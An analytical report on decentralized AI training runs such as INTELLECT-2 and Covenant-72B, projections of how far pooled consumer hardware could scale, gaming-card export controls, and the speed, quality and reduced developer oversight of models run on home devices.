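Gaming cards could take part in the INTELLECT-2 training run. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, gives a machine with four RTX 3090s as an example of sufficient hardware. These cards have 96 GB of memory in total, enough for the model and its working space. The company also planned to give slower machines problems with shorter time limits for thinking, so that they would finish at about the same time as faster ones.

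Most gaming PCs have only one graphics card, and an RTX 3090 or 4090 cannot hold this model at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits it would take about 16 GB, but INTELLECT-2's checks against cheating rejected the output of models compressed this way. Several PCs could split the model between them, and Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect later did this in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data.

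More than 800 nodes contributed, according to Epoch AI. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or username in their acknowledgements, and at least two of these appear to have co-written the report. If the list is nearly complete, the average contributor supplied over 40 nodes, which is more consistent with people who rented machines or owned many of them than with gamers who had one PC each. Some contributors had full H100 servers, which finished their work sooner. Gaming cards may therefore have made up many of the nodes but done a small part of the work.

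The run improved the model only slightly. It started from QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning. In tests run by the new model's developers, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 76.6 to 78.8, a gain of less than one of the competition's 30 problems. The score on a programming test rose from 66.1 to 67.8, while the score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The model also did not learn to think for a length of time set by the user, which was the run's second goal.

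INTELLECT-2 shows that scattered machines can do most of the computing in reinforcement learning, but not that they can build a strong model without a data center, because one company's clusters produced the starting model and another cluster applied all the updates. Prime Intellect used one central site for its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3. Sacra's company profile, *Prime Intellect*, lists the hardware as 512 H200s, another data-center chip.

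### Faulty and dishonest contributors

A project that accepts machines from strangers must cope with crashes, errors and cheating. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience avoided most of the risk of cheating by approving contributors in advance. INTELLECT-1's software therefore dealt mainly with failures. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and if one sent nothing for six seconds, the others continued without it.

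This worked when servers left one at a time. When 4 of 12 failed together, Jaghouar and colleagues went back to a saved copy of the model. They also paused the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new server joined, so that it could download the model. The pause was acceptable when a server joined every few days, but would not be for home PCs that come and go every evening. The software could also let a newcomer download the model while the others continued, but the developers rejected this option because newcomers' errors rose briefly at the start.

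Covenant-72B was trained on updates from strangers, so a central validator checked them. In each round, the validator took a sample of participants, applied each one's update to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved. It kept a running ranking of all participants. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to a participant with the improvement on other text. If an update helped more on the other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and its score fell. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average.

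On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator used 16.9. Some updates went unused because Covenant AI kept more participants than it needed, so that a spare could replace anyone who dropped out. Some of the rejected updates were poor in quality rather than attempts to cheat.

Checking INTELLECT-2's workers was easier because their text could be checked up to 100 times as fast as it was generated. While generating an attempt, a worker recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A validator could then run the finished text through the model and compare the fingerprints. This was fast because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, as it does with a prompt. Validators checked only a random sample of attempts, which workers could not predict.

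Other checks stopped workers from saving effort. A formula assigned problems to each worker based on its address, so workers could not pick easy ones. Validators also rejected attempts that ended at an unlikely point, because workers could otherwise submit short attempts and earn the same reward for less computing. A worker that failed a check was penalized and removed.

These systems handled between a few dozen and several hundred machines, and they relied on central services run by their organizers or by outside companies. INTELLECT-2 needed a central coordinator that stored the internet address of every worker. Covenant-72B's participants needed storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, to exchange their updates.

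### What home cards could have done

Home graphics cards could have done the amount of arithmetic these runs required. INTELLECT-1 averaged 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s over its 42 days. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, about 250 RTX 4090s could match that rate running constantly, or about 750 running eight hours a day. Covenant-72B would have needed roughly 900 cards running constantly, or 2,800 running eight hours a day. By comparison, Ethereum miners used about 23 million cards at their peak.

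Home connections could also have carried compressed updates. At 60 megabits per second, uploading Covenant-72B's 2 GB message takes about four and a half minutes, compared with 20 minutes of computing. Downloading the other participants' messages would take longer unless a server combined them first.

Memory was the larger obstacle to using home computers for these runs. One copy of INTELLECT-1's model would have filled at least seven 24 GB cards during training, and one copy of Covenant-72B's at least 49. Those cards would then have had to exchange data over home internet connections for every batch of text, whereas in the actual runs the servers' fast internal links carried this traffic.

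INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B tested connections between a few powerful servers, so they provide little evidence about training on home cards. INTELLECT-2 is direct evidence that machines with several gaming cards can generate attempts for reinforcement learning. For pretraining, the Pluralis runs came closest to home conditions. A breakdown of the cards in the volunteer run, with test results for the finished model, would show how well the method works outside data centers.

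## Projections of how far pooled training could grow

Pooled training over the internet will probably not match the largest data-center runs this decade, because its organizers are unlikely to gather enough machines. Epoch AI reached this conclusion in December 2025, and correcting some errors in its arithmetic mostly strengthens the conclusion. A run as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4 could require every gaming card in the world if the cards stayed in people's homes, whereas fewer than a million of the fastest cards would be enough if they were in one building.

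The projection covers communities and small companies that pool machines over ordinary internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats them separately from large cloud companies that split a training run among their own data centers. Those cloud companies can lay dedicated fiber. In a design from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the links between neighboring sites are 100 million times as fast as the assumed home upload speed.

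### The growth trend

Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs, the largest of their time, were growing about fivefold a year and used about 1,000 times as much computing as the largest pooled runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year:

years to catch up = log(1,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) = 5.0

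Epoch AI estimates that pooled training runs would take five and a half years to catch up with the largest runs, which would fit a 2,000-fold gap in compute. The true gap may be nearly that large, since Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as Consilience 40B. But if the gap is 1,000-fold, pooled runs would catch up at the end of 2030, so the trend alone barely supports the conclusion that they will not catch up this decade.

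The trend also started from a very small base. Dividing the compute of the largest pooled runs by 600,000 gives a starting point of at most about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under an hour. A few more servers would make a project that small many times larger, but would make little difference to one that already had twenty.

Growth has since slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, and its report was published 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished. That is growth of about fivefold a year, the same as for frontier runs. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times the size of Covenant-72B's, would have been due by then. Two runs are weak evidence for a growth rate, but pooled runs will never catch up with frontier runs if they grow no faster.

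### Whether bandwidth sets the limit

Epoch AI argues that slow links will not limit pooled training runs anytime soon. Its example is based on INTELLECT-1, whose servers exchanged 8-bit updates. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would cut the data to an eighth, so a model eight times as large could train over the same links. That run would use 64 times as much computing, because computing grows with the square of model size. Sending data while the servers compute would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the computing.

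Together these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still more than 30 times smaller than Grok 4's. The calculation also leaves out the data needed to identify which values the sender chose. If the sender chooses one value in four, identifying them takes at least 0.8 bits per parameter, almost as much as the values themselves. The saving is then closer to 4.4-fold than eightfold, and the first step allows about 20 times as much computing instead of 64.

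Better compression can make up for this. Covenant-72B's participants sent about 0.22 bits per parameter in each update, including the positions of the values sent, compared with INTELLECT-1's 8 bits. They exchanged updates every 30 steps instead of every 100, but still sent about 11 times less data per parameter for each training step. Epoch AI's optimism about links between servers therefore seems justified.

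The argument is weaker for home machines because it ignores memory. Training a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 takes about 1.3 terabytes of memory, twice what each server in that run had. A developer can use larger servers, as Covenant AI did, but a gaming card's memory is fixed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the promising results so far are mainly for models with a few billion parameters.

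### How much capacity a network could gather

Epoch AI makes three comparisons to estimate how large a pooled network could become. One compares it with the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimated at the time to be 15.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The largest sites had about 300,000 H100e, less than 2 percent of the total, so idle chips elsewhere could in theory support a very large run. But it does not estimate how many chips are idle, and it expects any project to get only a fraction of them. These are also data-center chips, so the comparison provides no evidence about hardware in homes.

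A network running at Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's generation of models needed for training. Folding@home's figure is inflated, as explained earlier, and the network did not stay at its peak for long. However, gaming cards have since become faster. The 280,000 graphics processors in Folding@home's three-day count would perform 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s if each matched the average gaming card assumed for 2025 and ran constantly at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore reasonable for a network with that many cards, before accounting for any loss on the links between them.

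The third comparison is with Bitcoin. Epoch AI multiplies the network's 943 quintillion guesses per second by an equipment cost of $30 million per quintillion, for a total of about $30 billion. It estimates that the same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Bitcoin's size is evidence only of how much people will invest in mining. An investor with $30 billion to spend on AI training would do better to build a data center, and Epoch AI itself expects frontier companies to do that.

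Epoch AI concludes from the examples of Folding@home and Bitcoin that today's largest training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. This range is probably right, because the corrected rate given earlier for Templar, Covenant-72B's network, is about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which implies possible growth of 27- to about 3,900-fold. The range does not fit Epoch AI's own figure for Templar of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, since Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times as high.

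Epoch AI makes a more important error in estimating how long the growth could last. It expects longer runs on larger networks to allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training computation as today, and concludes that growth could continue at its current rate for three to six years. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, pooled runs would reach those limits much sooner. The three-to-six-year estimate instead uses fourfold growth a year, which is the rate at which the gap closes.

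| Limit | Growth in training computation | Time to reach it at 20-fold a year | Remaining gap to frontier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home's peak | 50-fold | 1.3 years | about 160-fold |
| Bitcoin's investment | 5,000-fold | 2.8 years | about 20-fold |

Pooled runs would therefore reach either limit well before they caught up. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion better than Epoch AI's own calculation does, because six years of growth at the stated rates would have closed the gap.

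Ethereum is a better comparison for consumer hardware than Bitcoin because its miners used graphics cards. If the roughly 23 million cards mining Ethereum at its peak had matched the average gaming card assumed for 2025, they could have performed 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. That is three times the computation used to train Grok 4, so a paid network of consumer cards could supply enough computation for a frontier training run. But this assumes that training a single model together would not slow the cards down.

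### A frontier run on home gaming cards

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP requires 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s to finish in 100 days. An RTX 4090 at 40 percent utilization performs about 66 trillion FLOP/s, or 33 trillion if it spends half its time waiting for data. At the lower rate, the run would take about 1.8 million of these cards running for the full 100 days.

The table also assumes that each card is available for only eight hours a day, and that the run needs six times as much computing because many copies of the model train separately. The right-hand column uses the average gaming card, which is about an eighth as fast as an RTX 4090.

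| Step | RTX 4090s | Average gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| Running without pause | 1.8 million | 14 million |
| Available eight hours a day | 5.3 million | 43 million |
| Six times as much computing | 32 million | 260 million |
| Cards assumed to exist | 10 million | 250 million |

The run would need about three times as many RTX 4090s as there are gaming cards at least that fast, or slightly more average gaming cards than exist. The figure of 10 million for the faster cards is based on a guess that they make up 4 percent of all gaming cards. A network the size of Ethereum's, running day and night, would supply about a quarter of the computing the run needs, after the same losses for links and copies.

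Fewer cards would be needed under more favorable assumptions. If the cards lost no time to communication, were available 60 percent of the day, as Anderson's sources suggest for desktop computers, and training separate copies of the model only doubled the computing needed, the run would take 24 million average cards, about as many as mined Ethereum at its peak. This is possible in principle, but it would require better training methods and a reward that attracts as many cards as mining did. Templar also pays its contributors, but Covenant-72B used an average of only 17 servers per update.

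The sixfold penalty depends on the number of copies, and therefore on the size of the model. xAI has not published Grok 4's size, but the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives an estimate for a model with N parameters:

computing = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

For a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the model has about 2 trillion parameters (N). Training each copy takes 33 terabytes of memory, or at least 1,360 cards with 24 GB each. If a third of the 32 million RTX 4090s were online at any time, they could hold about 7,700 copies. Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of just under six.

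A comment in the forum discussion *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes a second data point, a Prime Intellect test with a 1.1-billion-parameter model in which four nodes needed 20 percent more computing than a single cluster to reach the same result. If every further fourfold increase raised the requirement by another 20 percent, 7,700 copies would need about 3.2 times as much computing as a single cluster. The real penalty could be well outside this range.

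Chains of 1,360 home cards would also be hard to keep running. If each card stayed online for eight hours, each chain would lose a card about every 21 seconds. The replacement would need 24 GB of parameters and optimizer data, which would take 53 minutes to upload over one home connection, so the network would need many spare cards that already held the right part of the model.

Delays between cards would also slow training. At 100 milliseconds per connection, data would take more than two minutes to pass through the chain, and the gradients would take as long to return. Each chain could then make at most about 32,000 updates in 100 days, compared with the 235,000 used to train DeepSeek-V3. Cards could work on other text while they waited, but each update would then use far more text than developers normally find efficient. Connecting only nearby homes would shorten the delays, and training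 on slightly outdated parameters would avoid some of the waiting.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle for each owner than for the project as a whole. Running an RTX 4090 at full power for eight hours a day costs $54 over 100 days at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running 32 million cards would cost $1.7 billion, or somewhat less if they spent half their time waiting. About 10.5 million cards would be online at a time, drawing up to 4.7 gigawatts. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's GB200, a data center could do the same run with about 100 megawatts at 8-bit precision, or about 200 megawatts at 16-bit.

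Long argues that low utilization matters less in pooled training because people can use their devices for other things at the same time. This is true for an owner who has already bought the card, but low utilization still means the project must recruit more cards and use more electricity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* recommends that developers agree on a standard way to compare the full dollar cost of pooled and centralized training. Without one, claims that pooled training is cheaper are hard to assess.

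The number of home cards needed would also keep rising. If frontier runs continue to grow fivefold a year, a run two years after Grok 4's would need 25 times as many cards of the same speed. At the 30 percent annual growth assumed earlier, total consumer capacity would rise by only about 70 percent over those two years.

### Gaming cards in one facility

An organization that buys gaming cards and puts them in one building doesn't have to rely on home internet connections or part-time availability. The cards can also exchange updates often enough to avoid most of the penalty for training separate copies of a model. At 40 percent utilization, about 880,000 RTX 4090s could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, 1/36 of the number needed in homes. They would draw nearly 400 megawatts, making the facility as conspicuous as a large data center.

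Reaching 40 percent utilization with so many gaming cards would be difficult. According to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Nvidia's drivers block its GPUDirect RDMA feature on gaming cards, which slows communication between machines. The feature lets a GPU exchange data with a network adapter without first copying it to the computer's main memory.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied whether Chinese organizations might build such facilities, since US export rules restrict gaming cards less than data-center chips. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, published in 2024, simulates purchases through 2035 in three scenarios:

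- In the baseline, buyers import cards legally but limit their purchases to avoid provoking stricter rules. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on gaming cards does not change much.
- With massive investment, they buy as many as they can and keep broad access to the market. IAPS calls this implausible, because the United States would probably respond, and treats it as an upper bound.
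- With improved enforcement, they have less access to legal imports and must also smuggle cards.

IAPS estimates that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as the AI chips IAPS expected China to produce domestically.

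IAPS expected the stockpile to let buyers replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, train a model with the amount of computing it then anticipated for GPT-5. The claim about GPT-4 is plausible, since 100,000 RTX 4090s at 40 percent utilization could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 35 days. But IAPS did not expect such a stockpile to keep pace with frontier training runs.

IAPS also projected that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. In nominal speed, the gap was already larger in 2025. Nvidia's GB200 has six times the 8-bit rate of an RTX 5090, or twelve times if the card must keep its running totals in 32 bits. This suggests that gaming cards have fallen behind sooner than IAPS expected, although nominal rates are not measured training speeds.

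A wider speed gap also reduces gaming cards' price advantage. IAPS found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and delivered three to six times as much nominal performance per dollar. If an RTX 5090 cost exactly a tenth as much as a GB200, it would deliver 0.8 to 1.7 times as much performance per dollar. A lower card price would raise that ratio, but the buyer must also pay for more servers, network equipment and electricity.

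Chinese organizations have also obtained many data-center chips directly. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity. For 8-bit calculations, the central estimate equals the computing power of 1.6 to 3.1 million RTX 5090s, depending on the precision used for running totals. This is comparable to the large stockpiles that IAPS considered, without the extra work of adapting gaming cards. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

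Chinese buyers may also now find it easier to get AI chips legally. A US licensing policy of January 2026 could allow exports of up to 900,000 H200-equivalents to China, not counting future growth in the limit, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The limit does not show how many chips Chinese buyers have received, but large shipments would give them less reason to stockpile gaming cards.

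Chinese firms adapted some gaming cards for AI work by fitting the RTX 4090D, a version of the RTX 4090 for the Chinese market, with 48 GB of memory, twice the usual amount. Zuhair's *Chinese AI Firms Are Reportedly Dumping NVIDIA’s RTX 4090D GPUs* cites a DigiTimes report that firms later sold such cards because demand for AI computing had fallen. The report suggests that these firms bought gaming cards to meet a temporary need rather than to build a long-term stockpile.

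IAPS expected the incentive to collect gaming cards to depend mainly on whether China could produce enough good AI chips of its own. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese manufacturers could not supply enough of them, and it was still uncertain whether they would be able to. Of 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, developers had trained more than 90 percent on Western hardware. If both smuggling and legal exports fell sharply before Chinese production caught up, gaming cards could become attractive again.

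## Tests of AI models running on consumer devices

Training a frontier model on home gaming cards would take millions of them, but some finished models can run on one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one gaming card matched frontier models from about 6 to 12 months earlier. The strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are closer to the frontier, but they are too large for a single card and run slowly on home hardware.

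### Fitting a model into home memory

A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16 bits each, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, most often 4. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block. Including the scaling factors, Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the quantized model takes up 17 GB.

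The card also has to hold the cache, which is the stored data about earlier tokens, and some supporting software:

memory = 0.54 bytes × number of parameters + cache + overhead

Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB for overhead. That leaves room for a model of up to about 27 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and 40 billion on a 32 GB card. Some models reason at length before they answer and write 20,000 tokens on average. Their cache grows to about 16 GB, which lowers the limit on the 32 GB card to about 25 billion parameters.

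Quantization lowers accuracy very slightly at 8 bits and sometimes noticeably at 4, especially in small models. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) kept the unusually large 0.1 percent of values at 16 bits, stored the rest at 8, and found a negligible effect on quality. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on an iPhone 16 Pro. It answered 42.5 percent of their test questions correctly at 16 bits, 40.5 percent at 8 and 38 percent at 4. The same model at 4 bits scored 44.5 percent on a desktop, so the phone's software and small memory also lowered the score.

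Developers can also design a model to use only part of its parameters for each token. In such a model, called a mixture of experts, each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. The machine still has to store all 30 billion, but it reads only a tenth of them for each token, which raises the speed limit set by memory bandwidth about tenfold. A mixture of experts usually performs worse than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, which is a drawback where memory is scarce.

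A model that is still too large for the graphics card's memory can keep some of its parameters in the computer's main memory. One method sends these parameters to the graphics card whenever it needs them. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that a model with 175 billion parameters at 16 bits would need at least 11 seconds per token this way, because 350 GB must pass through a slot that carries 31.5 GB per second. The other method leaves some layers in main memory and has the CPU compute them.

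*Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the second method slows a desktop PC with an RTX 2080 Ti, an older gaming card with 11 GB of memory. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fit on the card and generated 50 tokens per second. A 30-billion-parameter model also needed main memory and generated 5 tokens per second. A 70-billion-parameter model was too large for the card and main memory combined, so the PC kept rereading parts of it from disk and took ten seconds per token.

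### Speeds on a phone, a gaming card and a desktop

The phone is the most limited of the three. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the iPhone 16 Pro's memory bandwidth as 60 GB per second. Qwen3-4B takes up about 2.2 GB at 4 bits, so the phone cannot generate more than 28 tokens per second with this model. They report 37 seconds per answer rather than a token rate. An Apple desktop with nine times the bandwidth took 3.5 seconds, about a tenth as long, as expected if bandwidth sets the speed. With the smaller model in Tummalapalli and colleagues' tests, the same kind of phone sustained about 24 tokens per second.

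Saad-Falcon and colleagues' 16-bit result for the phone is harder to explain, because at that precision Qwen3-4B's parameters alone need 8 GB, which is all the memory the phone has. Either the phone loaded part of the model from storage or the 16-bit label is wrong.

A gaming card with 24 to 32 GB of memory can run much larger models at a comfortable reading speed. In tests by Li and colleagues, an RTX 2080 Ti gaming card generated 67 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model and 50 with a 14-billion-parameter model, using roughly 47 and 61 percent of its memory bandwidth of 616 GB per second. If an RTX 5090 used the same share of its bandwidth, it would generate an estimated 50 to 60 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model.

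In some desktops, the graphics processor and the main processor share one large pool of memory. The Apple Mac Studio that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested, which has an M4 Max chip, has 128 GB. That is four times as much as an RTX 5090 has, but the Mac's bandwidth of 546 GB per second is less than a third of the RTX 5090's. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b takes about 65 GB at 4 bits, so it fits in the Mac's memory. If the chip had to read all 120 billion parameters for every token, it could generate at most 8 tokens per second. The model uses at most 20 billion parameters for each token, which raises the limit to at least 50.

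Li and colleagues report measured speeds of 4 to 17 tokens per second for ordinary models with 32 to 70 billion parameters on dedicated home machines, among which they include the Mac Studio. The M4 Max's memory bandwidth would allow 14 to 32 tokens per second, so the measured speeds are also about a third to a half of that maximum.

These speeds are fine for short answers but too slow for long tasks. A model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would take about six minutes on the RTX 5090 and at least 20 minutes on the dedicated machines. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also compared the Mac with a server of eight H100s on multi-step tasks that use software tools. MiniMax-M2.5, a large open model, completed 37.5 percent of 80 command-line tasks on the Mac and 39.7 percent on the server, a difference within the margin of error. The Mac took 11 times as long. This ratio is more informative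 than the reported times of 22 and 2 seconds, which seem too short for whole tasks of this kind.

### Splitting one model among several machines

Owners can also combine machines to run a model too large for any one of them. Borzunov and colleagues' Petals system does this over the internet using pipeline parallelism. Each volunteer's machine holds some consecutive layers of the model, and the user's program has to send data through the whole chain for every token.

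Each message contains only a few kilobytes, so low bandwidth matters little, but the delay at each hop adds up. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on ten RTX 3090 gaming cards with ten simultaneous users. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second lowered each user's speed only from 1.17 to 1.05 tokens per second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds lowered it to 0.34.

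Another test of Petals ran BLOOM on eight gaming cards and six workstation cards, pooled from real machines in Europe and North America. The pooled cards generated 0.83 tokens per second, about 20 times as fast as one RTX 3090 that fetched the parameters from main memory and needed 23 seconds per token.

Volunteers' machines can disconnect in the middle of an answer, and their part of the cache is then lost. Petals therefore has the user's program keep a copy of everything it sent to each machine. If one disconnects, the program sends the copy to a replacement, which rebuilds the missing cache. In a test with a smaller model and 1,024-token texts, one transfer in a thousand failed. Petals processed 7.8 tokens per second, while a system that started over after every failure processed 0.5.

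Later systems have improved on Petals without removing the delay between machines. *Parallax* (2025) reports tests on volunteers' machines in which better scheduling raised throughput over earlier decentralized systems by 58 percent on average and 3.6-fold at best. BloomBee, the system in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026), compresses messages between machines without losing information. It also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass.

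Delays between devices in a single home are only a few milliseconds. Li and colleagues connected an Apple laptop, a laptop with an RTX 3070, the desktop with the RTX 2080 Ti and a phone over Wi-Fi. Together the four had 37 GiB of free memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Their software, prima.cpp, arranges the devices in a ring and passes each token around it several times. While one device computes, the others load their next few layers from disk. They load only a few at a time because a device that loads too far ahead overwrites layers it has not used yet.

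The table gives tokens per second for Llama models at 4 bits.

| Parameters | Desktop alone | Four devices with prima.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 67 | 67 |
| 14 billion | 50 | 50 |
| 30 billion | 5.0 | 14 |
| 45 billion | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 60 billion | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| 70 billion | 0.10 | 1.5 |

The first two rows are identical because prima.cpp leaves out devices that would slow the others down, so it runs small models on the desktop alone. Exo, a popular program that assigns layers in proportion to each device's memory, ran the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 tokens per second, far slower than the desktop alone. Pooling devices helps only when a model does not fit on the best machine. With speculative decoding, prima.cpp reached 26 tokens per second for a 32-billion-parameter model and 2.3 for the 70-billion-parameter model. At 2.3 tokens per second, a 20,000-token answer takes about 2.4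 hours.

### How far home models lag behind the frontier

Epoch AI's August 2025 study compared the best model of any kind with the best open model that fit on one gaming card. It limited the open models to 28 billion parameters for the years of the RTX 4090 and to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 appeared. For each test, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's top scores by release date and measured the lag as the average time between the two lines.

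| Test | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | combined score on several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions with ten choices | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 |
| LMArena | users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier.

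The first three tests are not independent, since the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for specific benchmarks, so the longer lag in users' votes may be closer to everyday experience. However, the gap on LMArena was shrinking, with small models' ratings rising by 125 points a year and the frontier's by 80. The study leaves out models that spill into main memory, and its size limits assume short conversations.

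Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its work on the subject with entries up to late October 2026, lists no newer edition of this study, but it does list newer measurements for open models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that their average lag since January was four months, up from three months in an earlier study. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

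The four-month figure is lower mainly because it includes open models of any size, even those like DeepSeek-V3 that are far too large for one graphics card. The rule for catching up is also generous, since an open model counts as level with an older frontier model unless the older one is significantly better. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The studies also cover different periods and tests, so subtracting one lag from the other does not give the time it takes to shrink a model to fit on one card.

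The ECI scores allow a rough update for home hardware. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. It is Alibaba's hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, within the 40-billion limit for an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the lag by the stricter rule was at least ten months. This estimate rests on one model, and the uncertainty range for its score includes the score of GPT-5, which came out less than seven months before it. A copy compressed to 4 bits might also score lower than the hosted version.

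Other evidence suggests that public benchmarks overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train for. It concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from companies that host open models badly. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, criticizes the ECI because its coding tests use a simple setup instead of the more elaborate software that developers train their models to work with.

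Saad-Falcon and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion, reporting that local models can answer 88.7 percent of one-off chat and reasoning questions. But they count a question as answered if any model in a pool got it right, and a user cannot know in advance which model that will be. If twelve models guessed at random on a question with ten choices, at least one would be right 72 percent of the time. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.4 percent of the questions and needs a machine like the 128 GB Mac. Qwen3-14B, which fits on a gaming card, answered 60 percent.

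Home models are improving despite the lag. In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), a developer of local AI software, predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a leading Chinese open model, in about 18 months. Epoch AI's measured lag would suggest a shorter wait, of a year or less.

### What a developer can no longer do

When people use a model through a developer's website or app, every request passes through computers that the developer controls. The developer can keep logs and search them for misuse, filter requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can correct the model for everyone or withdraw it.

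A downloaded model can run without the developer's computers. Li and colleagues list private data and offline use among the main advantages of running a model at home, but these features also prevent the developer from overseeing how the model is used. The developer cannot see requests, add a filter, or close a user's account. It also cannot recall copies or make their owners install a correction. A license can forbid harmful uses, but the developer would have to learn of violations without seeing the requests.

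Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers some protection, because the refusal behavior is stored in the parameters that users download. However, users can change those parameters, and the developer cannot check whether a particular copy still behaves as it did on release. The developer fully controls only the decisions made before release, including what to train into the model, how to test it and whether to publish it.

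Pooled systems spread this control out but do not remove it. In Petals, no central operator handles every request, but strangers' machines process the user's text, and Borzunov and colleagues name privacy as a limitation. A company that rents someone a server to run an open model could close that person's account. The largest open models usually need rented servers, so more oversight is possible for them than for models that fit on a gaming card.

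Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model at computer security tasks, was six to seven months behind the best closed models at these tasks. In another test, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. If Osman is right about its predecessor, a model running on a gaming card could do similar work by about 2028.

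### How many copies gaming cards could run

The 35-billion-parameter model behind Qwen 3.5 Flash takes up about 19 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Under Epoch AI's allowances, a 24 GB card could hold a conversation of about 3,400 tokens alongside the model, and a 32 GB card could hold one of about 12,000. Each card could therefore run one copy for one user, or a few copies with very short conversations.

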